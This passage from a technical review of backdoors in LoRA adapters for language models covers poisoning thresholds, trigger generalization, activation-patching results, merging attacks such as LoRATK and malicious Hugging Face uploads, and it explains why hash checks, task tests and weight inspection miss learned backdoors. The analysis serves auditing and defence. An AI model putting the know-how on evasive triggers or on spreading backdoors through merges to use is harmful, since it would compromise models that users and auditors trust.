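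Lelle gives the share of poisoned data as 4.2%, but 25 examples out of 571 is 4.4%. The 100% figure comes from a single training run. Lelle trained three adapters at each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, then did a smaller set of runs on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The table gives average attack success, with an asterisk where there was only one run.

| Poisoned examples | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
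|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 25 | 100%* | 100%* |

On the smaller model, the backdoor went from useless with about 10 examples to reliable with about 25. Average success was 56% with 19 examples, 92% with 23 and 94% with 24. Runs differed widely in the middle of this range. With 22 examples, the average was only 69%, lower than with 20 or 21, and the standard deviation was 22 points.

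Each of Lelle's runs used a single random seed to pick the poisoned prompts, set the adapter's starting weights and shuffle the training data. Any of the three could have caused the differences between runs. The experiment therefore can't establish Lelle's conclusion that it matters which malicious prompts the attacker picks for poisoning, though the conclusion may be true.

The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. Ten were enough for an average success rate of 85%, and clean accuracy stayed between 96.6% and 98.3%. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer trained parameters to learn a new behaviour. If the pattern continues, adapters for today's much larger models could be easier to backdoor, though Lelle tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

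### What the adapter learned to recognise

All the poisoned examples began with the same phrase. An adapter could have fitted them by responding to the whole phrase, to the word "RFC", to the word "per", or to any citation of a technical authority with a section number. Lelle expected it to respond to any such citation, reasoning that a low-rank adapter could store a general pattern more compactly than an exact string.

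To find out, Lelle put 42 phrases in front of the malicious prompts and counted how often each phrase got the prompts through. The phrases included citations of other RFCs and of other standards such as ISO 27001, section numbers on their own, and unrelated rare words. The table compares the Qwen 1.5B adapter with one for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Both had 25 poisoned examples, and the Llama adapter is the most successful of three.

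| Text placed before the malicious prompt | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% |
| The trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 98% | 74% |
| Other RFC citations, with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| Other RFC citations, without one | 81% | 27% |
| Other standards, with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Other standards, without one | 16% | 59% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 27% |
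| Rare, unrelated phrases | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter had learned to respond to "RFC". Citing a different RFC worked nearly as well as the original phrase, and leaving out the section number made little difference. Citing another standard in the same form mostly failed to trigger the behaviour. Lelle calls this token-level generalization, as opposed to structural generalization. The trigger worked as well in lower case, even though "rfc" and "RFC" are different tokens, so the name is slightly too narrow. The gate probably responds to a direction in the model's internal vectors that the two spellings share.

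Adapters trained on fewer poisoned examples depended more on the exact trigger phrase. One adapter trained on 20 let through 53% of malicious prompts with the original trigger and 26% with other RFC citations. Lelle suggests that the adapter first memorizes the string and later simplifies it to the one word. The evidence is thin because it comes from one adapter at each poisoning level, and the two rates were closer at 15 examples (25% and 16%) than at 20.

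The Llama adapter had learned something else from the same data. RFC citations worked less well than citations of other standards. When Lelle sorted the phrases by their first letters, the reason became clear. Phrases beginning with "per" succeeded 90% of the time on average, and the rest 10%. A second Llama adapter showed nearly the same split, 84% against 6%. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" got 90% of malicious prompts past the first adapter, apparently because Llama's tokenizer splits off the same "per" at the start. The trigger in capital letters succeeded only 8% of the time. (There was just one phrase of each of these last two kinds.)

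Lelle could not explain why the Qwen backdoor responds to a rare technical term and the Llama backdoor to a common preposition. The two models split text into tokens differently, and the words have different frequencies in their pretraining data, but no experiment separated these possible causes. Many ordinary sentences begin with "per", so the Llama backdoor could activate by accident, and a user might notice. The Qwen backdoor would activate mainly in texts that cite RFCs.

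Lelle then trained three more Qwen 1.5B adapters with a different trigger, a phrase in which the writer claims an administrator's authorization and quotes a code. This trigger is about twice as long as the previous one and consists mostly of common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, attack success averaged 79%, and clean accuracy was again about 96%. These adapters did not depend on any single word. In the adapter Lelle describes in detail, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time. Replacing the verb or changing the code reduced this only to 78%, while putting the phrase in capitals reduced it to 42%. None of the other kinds of phrase, including plain claims of authority, worked more than 3% of the time.

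According to Lelle, this is probably because the longer phrase contains no single rare word that the adapter can rely on, so it needs several common words together. But the Llama adapter relied on a common word when a rare one was available, so rarity cannot be the full explanation. The two triggers also differ in length, subject and wording, and one comparison is not enough to show which of these mattered.

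The longer trigger is harder for an auditor to find. Someone who tried a few RFC citations on the first Qwen adapter would discover its backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. With the longer trigger, only a phrase close to the original exposes the backdoor, so any test that runs a fixed list of phrases through the model, including Lelle's own behavioural detector, will miss it unless the list contains such a phrase.

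### Where in the model the backdoor acts

Lelle used activation patching to find which parts of the adapted model produced its response to the trigger. A researcher using this technique records some of one model's internal values, runs a second model on the same input, and overwrites its values with the recorded ones. If the second model's behaviour disappears, that behaviour depended on the replaced values.

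The experiment compared one clean and one backdoored adapter for Qwen 1.5B on 30 malicious prompts that contained the trigger. Lelle replaced the outputs of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers at a time, and moved this window through all 28 layers. With no outputs replaced, the backdoor let through 73% of the prompts.

Three kinds of matrix were involved. One was the value projection in the attention part of the layer, and the other two were in the MLP, which in this model has gate, up and down projections. The gate and up projections both take the incoming vector as input. The MLP applies the activation function to the gate projection's output, multiplies the result by the up projection's output, and passes the product to the down projection, which produces the MLP's output.

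| Outputs replaced | Lowest attack success | Layers | Windows (of 25) below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value projection | 47% | 20–23 | 0 |
| Gate projection | 10% | 17–20 | 6 |
| Down projection | 3% | 18–21 | 13 |

Replacing MLP values in the later middle of the model almost removed the backdoor. An earlier version of the preprint proposed that the gate projection was the main pathway, because poisoning increased the weight change there by 2.9%, more than in any other matrix. The increase in the down projection was only 1.9%, but replacing its outputs had the larger effect. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much the behaviour depends on it.

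The structure of an MLP explains some of the difference between the two MLP matrices. The MLP's whole contribution passes through the down projection, so replacing the down projection's output replaces all of it, while replacing the gate's output leaves the up projection's altered values in place. The result supports the claim that the later MLP layers matter, but it doesn't show that the adapter stored the backdoor specifically in the down projection.

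The value projection may play a part, although Lelle describes it as uninvolved. Replacing it in the most sensitive layers reduced attack success from 22 prompts in 30 to 14. The experiment did not cover the query, key and output projections. The starting rate of 22 in 30 (73%) is also puzzling, because the same adapter had let through all 60 malicious prompts in the main test. Lelle attributes the lower rate partly to the smaller sample, but if the 30 prompts came from that test, all of them should have got through. Until someone repeats the experiment with more adapters, the evidence supports the importance of the MLP fairly well, but not the finer ranking.

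The MLP result agrees with other research on capacity. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the MLP stored about 50% more information per trained parameter than adapters on attention, and an adapter has to store a link between a phrase and an arbitrary answer.

### Does a low rank protect?

Several experiments found that backdoors are weaker in low-rank adapters, even though a gate needs only one direction and limiting the rank would therefore seem to do little to prevent a backdoor.

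Lelle repeated the training with 25 poisoned examples at ranks 8 and 32, with three runs each. At rank 8, average attack success was 52.8%, and the three runs were within a few points of each other. At rank 32 it was 100%, as it had been in the single run at rank 16. Clean accuracy was between 95% and 97% at every rank, so using rank 8 roughly halved the backdoor's success with little effect on the stated task.

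Slow learning is a more plausible reason for the rank-8 backdoor's unreliability than lack of capacity, which is unlikely. A rank-8 adapter on all of this model's matrices has about 9 million trained numbers. At 2 bits each, the low end of what Tan and colleagues measured for rank-1 adapters on Qwen models, it could store about 18 million bits, far more than it needs to link one phrase to one answer. But Lelle stopped training after 200 steps, or fewer than six passes through the data. At rank 16, using 19 poisoned examples instead of 25 had about the same effect as halving the rank. This suggests that a few more examples or longer training could make a rank-8 backdoor reliable, though Lelle did not test this.

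A group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore has gone further and proposed low-rank training as a defence. The group had developed an attack called ProAttack, in which the trigger is the wording of the instruction that comes with each training example. The poisoned examples have correct labels and natural text, so searching for wrong labels or odd words will not find them. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several text classification tests, in some cases with only six poisoned examples. NTU Singapore's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* describes an experiment on radiology reports in which the compromised model wrongly answered that no treatment was needed 78% to 81% of the time when the trigger was present.

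Four existing defences did not consistently stop ProAttack. Training with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning substantially reduced the attack's success and mostly preserved clean accuracy. Two other methods that train few parameters had a similar effect. Raising the LoRA rank made the attack more successful again. The researchers argue that a model has to update all its parameters to link a trigger with a label, and that LoRA prevents this. This is wrong as a general claim, because Lelle's adapters formed such a link at rank 16, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* lists other backdoors trained with LoRA or QLoRA.

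The two sets of results are compatible because the poisoned data differed. In ProAttack, each poisoned example has the correct label, which the model can learn to predict from the text alone. The trigger makes the prediction only slightly easier, so an adapter that learns slowly may never rely on it. Lelle's poisoned examples had wrong labels, and only the trigger distinguished them from the same prompts with correct labels, so the adapter could not fit them without learning the trigger. The Singapore group designed its defence for correctly labelled poison and left wrongly labelled poison to further study. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, told Help Net Security that the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA's role as a general defence "remains limited in practice".

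Low-rank adapters sometimes resist training on wrong labels, though. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, on six tasks with yes-or-no answers. They added a short string of symbols to some of the training texts and gave those texts the labels the attacker wanted. Rank-8 adapters resisted this backdoor better than full fine-tuning did, by up to 30% on two of the tasks, and about equally well on one. Resistance declined as the rank rose from 4 to 512.

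They also tested a cruder attack, which changes labels at random to make the model worse in general. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning under this attack, and the lowest ranks did worst. Accuracy at classifying film reviews, for example, dropped markedly at ranks below 16. Lowering the rank to guard against backdoors may therefore make the adapter more vulnerable to randomly mislabelled data.

Liang and colleagues explain both results by how training on one example changes the model's answer on another. If the two examples push the weights in similar directions, the model can't easily learn different answers for them. In full fine-tuning of a single layer, this similarity depends on the dot product of the two input vectors, x·x′. With LoRA it depends on (Ax)·(Ax′), where A has reduced each vector to r numbers. At rank 8, A discards all but 8 of the directions in which a text with the trigger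 could differ from the same text without it. A backdoor requires the model to distinguish those two texts, which gets harder as fewer directions remain. Random wrong labels do damage by moving the model away from the right answers on similar texts, so the weaker separation helps that attack.

The analysis strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, in which A keeps its random starting directions throughout training. In a real adapter, training can turn a row of A towards the trigger, which is how the gate described at the start of this section forms. One of Liang and colleagues' predictions, about how A's starting values affect random mislabelling, failed, and they mention the movement of the weights as a possible reason. Their theory probably explains why a low rank slows the learning of a backdoor better than it explains whether the adapter can eventually hold one.

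How much any of this helps depends on who trains the adapter. An attacker might add poisoned examples to internet data that a company uses to train its own adapter. The attacker cannot choose the rank or the length of training, and does not see the result. A low rank may then weaken the backdoor, perhaps enough to make it useless, with little loss in performance if the task is simple. ProAttack and the experiments by Liang and colleagues are both about this kind of attacker.

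A low rank does not protect against a backdoor that is already in the base model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines models that an attacker has poisoned through full fine-tuning, with a rare word or an ordinary sentence as the trigger, and finds that later LoRA training on clean data does not remove the backdoor. A low rank restricts the changes an adapter can make, which makes a backdoor harder to remove as well as harder to learn.

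An attacker who publishes a finished adapter has far more control. They choose the rank, the number of poisoned examples and the length of training, and could test the backdoor before uploading the file. In Lelle's three Llama runs with 25 poisoned examples, attack success ranged from under 30% to about 97%, and a publisher would release the best one. Lelle's threat model allows the attacker to do all of this, but the attacker in the experiments only added examples to the data. The 52.8% at rank 8 is therefore what an attacker gets with very little effort, and a low rank in an adapter's configuration file should not reassure an auditor.

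## What happens when adapters are shared and combined?

An attacker who publishes a backdoored adapter needs people to download it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that it is easier to get people to download an adapter than a whole model. Few people would try a stranger's model when well-known companies offer tested ones, but an adapter is small and easy to try. Users also combine adapters, or load them on base models that the adapters' makers never tested, and either can change what an adapter does.

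### From maker to user

Most public sharing of language-model adapters happens on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. The publisher uploads the factors A and B with a small configuration file that lists the base model, the rank, the scaling constant and the adapted matrices. A model card, a page of text written by the publisher, usually explains what the adapter is for, but the weights may not match that description.

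*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) estimates that Hugging Face held hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters by early 2026. That estimate refers to the site's list of models made with Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, which includes other kinds of adapter. The other kinds are probably a small minority, because Liu and colleagues found in May 2025 that 92% to 96% of the adapters shared for four popular base models were LoRA. They also got over 36,000 results by searching the site for "LoRA". The two totals come from different ways of counting, so they do not show how fast the collection has grown.

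Far fewer adapters are usable for any one purpose. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* collected adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base model with the most adapters at the time, and kept 958. The researchers left out adapters with no licence information, an unsuitable file format or unusual features. A few of the rest either did not fit their stated base model or contained abnormally large or invalid numbers.

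*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found more problems in a random sample of 40 public adapters for each of several base-model families. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% were for a different base model from the one the researchers wanted, and another 18% had weights close to zero. The researchers found their sample by searching for names, which also returns adapters for related models, so the 66% doesn't measure how often publishers mislabel their adapters. But a user who searches the same way will run into the same problem. The near-zero adapters may never have been properly trained, since B starts at zero.

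The choice of which matrices to adapt seems to have changed over time. In the May 2025 counts, 1,299 of the 1,836 LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B covered only the query and value matrices. For the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 558 of 796 covered both the attention and MLP matrices.

A user who downloads an adapter can run it alone, merge it into the base model or load it together with others. Serving programs such as vLLM can swap adapters while the model runs, so two users of one service may get answers produced with different adapters. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes a commercial image-generation service with 874 adapters, where 22.3% of requests used at least one. Those adapters could form 381,501 pairs, but far fewer probably occur in practice because about 90% of the adapters ran on no more than two base models.

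### Why two adapters can behave unlike either

Suppose a user loads two adapters that change the same matrix by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. The layer's output is

y = Wx + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x

Within this matrix, each adapter adds exactly what it would have added alone. The adapters begin to interact at the next nonlinear step. For example, the base model might give an MLP unit the value −1 on some input, and each adapter might add 0.7. The activation function replaces negative values with zero, so the unit outputs zero with either adapter alone but 0.4 with both.

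| Adapters loaded | Value before activation | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0 |
| First only | −0.3 | 0 |
| Second only | −0.3 | 0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Testing each adapter alone would show no effect through this unit. The same can happen when the model chooses the next token.

Adapters also interact because layers come one after another. Let W be a matrix in an early layer and V a matrix in a later one, and ignore everything in between. If one adapter changes W by ΔW and another changes V by ΔV, the result is

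(V + ΔV)(W + ΔW)x = VWx + VΔWx + ΔVWx + ΔVΔWx

The second and third terms are what each adapter contributes alone. The last term appears only when both are loaded, because the later adapter then acts on vectors that the earlier one has changed, and it was not trained on such vectors. This term is often small, but it can be large, since a weight change can be much stronger than the base matrix in the directions where it acts.

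Some merging methods add a further complication by summing the factors instead of the weight changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, the first version of *LoRATK*, merged adapters this way. Leaving out the scaling constant, the merged change is

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, appear in neither adapter alone. At rank 1, B₁A₂ responds to the second adapter's inputs and produces the first adapter's output. If the first adapter has a backdoor, ordinary inputs for the second adapter's task will push the model towards the backdoor's answer. The trigger will also switch on the second adapter's output, through B₂A₁. At higher ranks, the effect depends on how the directions in the two files happen to pair up.

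These extra terms also depend on details that don't affect an adapter used alone. For example, doubling A₂ and halving B₂ leaves B₂A₂ unchanged but doubles B₁A₂ and halves B₂A₁. Two adapter files that behave identically in every test on their own can therefore produce different models when each is merged with the same other adapter.

### Does a backdoor survive a merge?

In their 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues merged a backdoored adapter with a harmless one. The adapters were for mathematics and programming, and a user who wanted both skills might merge them in the same way. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI, and the other made it answer questions about Joe Biden negatively.

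Both backdoors survived the merge in a weaker form. The backdoored mathematics adapter produced mentions of Amazon in 92.5% of the relevant answers when used alone, and in 80% after the merge with the harmless programming adapter. When the programming adapter had the backdoor instead, the rate fell from 85% to 55%. For the other backdoor, a language model rated the answers about Biden from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). They averaged 78 with two clean adapters and 45 when the mathematics adapter had the backdoor.

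(The paper's text gives 90% for the first merge, but its table for that experiment gives 80%, and the 90% matches a different experiment. All the Amazon rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of about 40 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.)

The merged model still outperformed the base model when the mathematics adapter contained the Amazon backdoor. It scored 30.5% on a mathematics test and 19.8% on a programming test, compared with 27.7% and 17.4% for the base model. Merging two clean adapters gave 31.4% and 22.8%. A user who checked only for improvement over the base model would have kept the merged model with the backdoor.

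The revised version, *LoRATK*, examines a different case, in which the attacker does the merging. The attacker trains one backdoor adapter, combines it with other people's useful published adapters, and uploads the results as new adapters. Merging needs no further training, so an attacker could easily spread one backdoor across many tasks. Liu and colleagues tested three hidden behaviours: complying with harmful requests, giving hostile answers and refusing harmless requests. The table shows average results for their recommended merging method.

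| Base model | Task | Score of the clean task adapter | Score after merging | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Common sense | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Common sense | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Medical questions | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
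| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Programming | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

The Llama and Mistral tests used different arrangements of triggers, so their results in the table can't be compared fairly. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time for both programming and medical questions.

The loss in task performance varied widely. On programming, both models scored more than a fifth lower than with the clean adapter, which a careful user might notice by testing the original adapter too. On common sense, Llama's average loss of 2.8 points came almost entirely from task adapters that covered only the query and key matrices. Scores with those adapters fell to 75.4%, while scores with the other kinds stayed at about 87%. Few people publish query-and-key adapters, so the usual loss would be well under a point. Llama scored 70.4% on the same tests without an adapter,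 so most users would see only a large improvement.

A backdoor does not survive every merge. With the simplest merging method, average attack success on Llama's common-sense tests was only 55.3%, ranging from 34% to 96.5% depending on which matrices the adapters covered. A user who merges a backdoored adapter with another may therefore weaken the backdoor without knowing it was there. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming their results apply to other kinds of backdoor.

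Both versions add to the evidence that backdoors act mainly through the MLP. In the first, deleting the MLP part of the mathematics adapter cut the rate of Amazon answers from 92.5% to 35% without lowering the mathematics score. In a test from the revised version, the same deletion reduced attack success from 100% to 0%. Lelle's experiments with a different trigger and a much smaller model also pointed to the MLP.

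### What has to be audited

A backdoor can also keep working when its adapter is loaded on a different base model. In 2024, Liu and colleagues took adapters trained on Llama-2-7B and loaded them on Llama-2-chat, Meta's version of the same model trained for safe conversation. The chat model still mentioned Amazon 60% of the time with the backdoored mathematics adapter, but only 15% of the time with the backdoored programming adapter. Even the clean programming adapter lowered the chat model's programming score from 13.8% to 12.4%. Testing an adapter on one base model therefore doesn't reliably show how its useful behaviour or its backdoor will carry over to another.

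Ding (2026) showed in *Colluding LoRA* that adapters that are harmless on their own and each pass review can make a model unsafe when someone loads them together.

The problem may also lie in the base model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a laboratory attack in which a backdoor in an image model stays dormant until someone adapts the model. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before adaptation, the same rate as in an untampered model, and on close to 99% afterwards. This shows that a base model can pass tests before adaptation and fail them later. However, the experiments used prompt learning, which trains an addition to the input and leaves the weights unchanged, so they don't show how well the attack would work with LoRA.

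A public site cannot test for all of this in advance. Ding points out that the work of checking single uploads grows in proportion to their number, while the work of checking pairs grows with its square. 10,000 adapters form nearly 50 million pairs, not counting sets of three or different base models. The person deploying a model has a much easier job, because they need to test only the exact base model and adapters they will run, at the strengths and with the merging method they will use. If any of these changes, the earlier test results may no longer hold. A service that lets users choose adapters for each request could restrict them to combinations it has tested.

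### Experiments and real incidents

Researchers built all the backdoors described so far. Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a publicly shared adapter. The known malicious uploads contain ordinary malware or hidden instructions, which work without changing what the model has learned.

Some of these uploads exploit pickle, an older file format that can run code when opened. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two such models, whose code gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Both were apparently online for more than eight months. Hugging Face's scanner had missed them, probably because the files were compressed unusually. It also failed to recognise dangerous code in deliberately broken files.

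The closest known case to a malicious adapter is a repository called "test-lora-weights". Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found that opening its supposed LoRA files ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it. This account comes from a single researcher. The attack was in the files' code. A format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, prevents this kind of attack but not a learned backdoor, because the backdoor is in the numbers themselves.

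In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An intruder with enough access could alter files that users already trust, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the broadest search for malicious models so far, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. It found five malicious repositories, which had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, but one person can download a model several times, and nobody knows how many computers the malware infected.

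All five repositories contained models in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file also holds a chat template, a short program that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads. Someone who alters the template can add instructions that the user never sees. In three of the repositories, a trigger phrase made the template add an instruction to download and run a script, which could work if the model had access to the computer's command line.

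The other two contained a Windows program that could steal passwords, hidden after the model's weights where ordinary software does not read. Their templates contained an instruction to begin each answer with a command that would start the program if the user ran it. The publisher uploaded both models with harmless templates and changed them days later. A check at upload would have missed the instruction, and a record of who published the file would not have revealed it either.

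To a user, the trigger phrase in the first three repositories would have looked much like a learned backdoor, but replacing the template removes it without changing the weights. The template can alter a model's behaviour as much as an adapter can, so an audit of the deployed combination has to include the template.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, queried Hugging Face on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled. He also found one of the models still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models, and the file's digital fingerprint matched the one Düzgün had published. These independent checks confirm the takedown and the identity of one file, but the total of five comes only from Düzgün's scan.

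The scan is weak evidence of how common learned backdoors are, because Düzgün's detection tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, and a backdoored adapter needs neither. To find a learned backdoor, someone would have to run the adapter on its trigger or recognise the backdoor in its weights. Such attacks may be rare for now, because a learned backdoor is useful only if the trigger reaches the model and the model's answer matters to the attacker, whereas hidden malware can steal passwords from anyone who runs it.

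## Why is a small change to the weights hard to audit?

An adapter file contains the whole change to the model, but it is hard to work out from the numbers what that change does. A small change can be harder to audit because it can determine an answer without standing out from the base weights. It is also easier to audit in one way, since a rank-16 change to a matrix has only 16 directions to examine.

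### Size and effect

An obvious check is to compare the size of the change with the size of the base weights. When a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W with Frobenius norm F multiplies a unit vector in a random direction, the squared length of the output averages F²/4,096, so a typical output has length F/64.

A rank-1 change with norm 0.01F adds 0.01F·b(a·x) to the output, where a and b are unit vectors. The gate, a, determines which inputs the adapter responds to.

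| Input of length 1 | a·x | Length added to the output | Share of the usual F/64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points along a | 1 | 0.01F | 64% |
| Points in a random direction | about 1/64 | about 0.00016F | 1% |

A change with 1% of the matrix's norm can therefore alter the output by almost two thirds on one input and hardly at all on others.

This calculation assumes that W responds about as strongly to the aligned input as to a random one. The share would be smaller if a lay along one of W's strongest directions and larger if it lay along a weak one. A real trigger would also only partly match a, and a match of 0.5 would halve the 64%. The calculation covers one matrix, while an adapter often changes more than a hundred, and their effects can add up or cancel. Whether the model's answer changes depends on what the later layers do with the altered output.

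Hu and colleagues' measurements on GPT-3 suggest that the example is not extreme. The rank-4 change had about a ninth of the query matrix's norm, F. If its four directions were equally strong, each would have a strength of about F/18. At a width of 12,288, a typical output for a unit-length input is about F/111, so on an input aligned with one of those directions, the change would add roughly six times the usual output.

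In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether changes of the same size do equal damage. They strengthened a trained adapter in one group of layers or another, keeping the total norm of the change equal, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. With a mathematics adapter for Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers that their theory marked as fragile, but only to 39 when they strengthened the other layers. This 240-fold difference was their most extreme result. On Qwen and Llama models, the damage differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

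Lelle did find that simple statistics based on the norm of the weight change perfectly separated the poisoned adapters in one set from the clean ones. But all the adapters in that set came from the same training recipe, so little besides the poison could make their norms differ. The poison increased the norms by less than 3%. Adapters on a public site come from many recipes, and in Xie and Alanwar's experiments, varying the rank and the learning rate changed the relative strength of an adapter's leading direction by more than a factor of ten. A 3% difference would be very hard to see among adapters that vary so much.

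### What ordinary checks miss

Organisations often verify a downloaded model by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash. Loading an adapter leaves the base model's file as it was, so its hash still matches the official one, however much the adapter changes the model's behaviour. The adapter's own hash only confirms that the file is the one its publisher uploaded. Malware scanners don't check learned behaviour either.

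Testing the adapter on its stated task also misses the backdoor, because the test is unlikely to include the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy well with a modest sample of past applications, but it learns almost nothing from that sample about how the model handles rare kinds of application. An attacker can choose one of these rare kinds as the trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one of every million ordinary prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the tester would see one more wrong answer among the adapter's ordinary mistakes.

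A better test would compare the adapter with a clean version of itself, trained on the same data without the poison, but no such version exists for a stranger's adapter. Sun and colleagues assume that a defender doesn't know the training data, the settings, the trigger or even the task. The defender can compare the adapted model with the base model, but the difference includes everything the adapter learned for its stated task. Retraining the adapter from the same data would help only partly, because two adapters trained on the same task can differ in most of their directions, as Hu and colleagues found.

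The number of adapters is a problem mainly for the sites that host them. Sun and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 on Hugging Face in January 2024, and by early 2026 the estimate was in the hundreds of thousands. Testing 200,000 adapters for an hour each would take one GPU about 23 years. A large company could do that with many GPUs at once, but testing each adapter for a day would take almost 550 GPU-years. Lelle points out that the computation needed to run test phrases also grows in proportion to the number of phrases. Someone who needs to check only one adapter can spend far longer on it.

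Apart from the matching hash, these difficulties have little to do with low rank. A fully fine-tuned model with a backdoor would also pass a malware scan and do well on its stated task, but it would be harder to inspect than an adapter because the change would involve far more directions.

### What an unmerged adapter exposes

The factors A and B give the weight change exactly, and a program can find its singular values without ever building the full matrix. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses a standard shortcut for this. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and let R₁ and R₂ be small matrices of r rows and r columns. The program writes B as Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A (A with its rows and columns exchanged) as Q₂R₂. The product is then

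BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The two outer matrices move vectors between the small space and the large one without stretching them, so all the stretching happens in the r-by-r matrix in the middle, whose singular values are the nonzero singular values of BA. At rank 16, the program analyses a matrix of 256 numbers instead of one with 16.8 million.

A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix in at most 16 directions. If it is applied to all seven matrices in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, it changes 224 matrices in at most 3,584 directions in total. Xie and Alanwar estimate that full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 345 directions per matrix in Llama-3.1-8B and 385 in Qwen2.5-7B.

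Even a few thousand directions are difficult to interpret. The decomposition sorts them by strength, and nothing in training makes each one correspond to a separate behaviour. A backdoor might use parts of several directions that also serve the stated task. An auditor also can't tell from the directions alone which words would produce an input along a given one, because that depends on the base model's earlier layers. So even though the auditor can see exactly what the adapter adds to the weights, they still have to run the model to learn what the addition does.

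### Recovering a merged adapter

Merging hides a change that was easy to isolate in the adapter file. The base matrix in the earlier example has 4,096 singular values with a root-mean-square size of F/64, or about 0.016F. The adapter adds one direction with a strength of 0.01F, which is weaker than many of the directions already in the matrix, and nothing in the merged matrix marks it as new.

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) notes that subtracting the pretrained weights from the merged weights gives exactly (α/r)BA, the adapter's update. This doesn't recover the original A, B and α, but the adapter affects the model's behaviour only through this product.

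The result also includes rounding errors. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which rounding can change a weight by up to 0.4%. Across the whole matrix, these errors would have a norm of about 0.15% of F. If they behave like random noise, they spread over all 4,096 directions, and the strongest direction has only about 0.005% of F. The adapter's direction, at 1% of F, is about 200 times as strong. Low rank helps the auditor here, because a high-rank change with the same norm would be much harder to pick out.

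Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, so it loses more precision. With 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values, and errors of about 10% of F are typical. By the same estimate, the strongest direction of the noise would have about 0.3% of F. The adapter's direction at 1% would still be visible, but a direction at 0.1% would not. QLoRA trains the adapter on a 4-bit copy of the base model. If the publisher merged the adapter into that copy, the auditor should subtract the same copy, because subtracting the original 16-bit model would leave the copy's quantisation errors in the result.

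If someone trained the model further after merging the adapter, subtracting the base weights gives the sum of all the changes, and there is no general way to separate that sum into its parts. The sum of several merged adapters still has a low rank, at most the total of their ranks, but later full fine-tuning would add a change spread over hundreds of directions.

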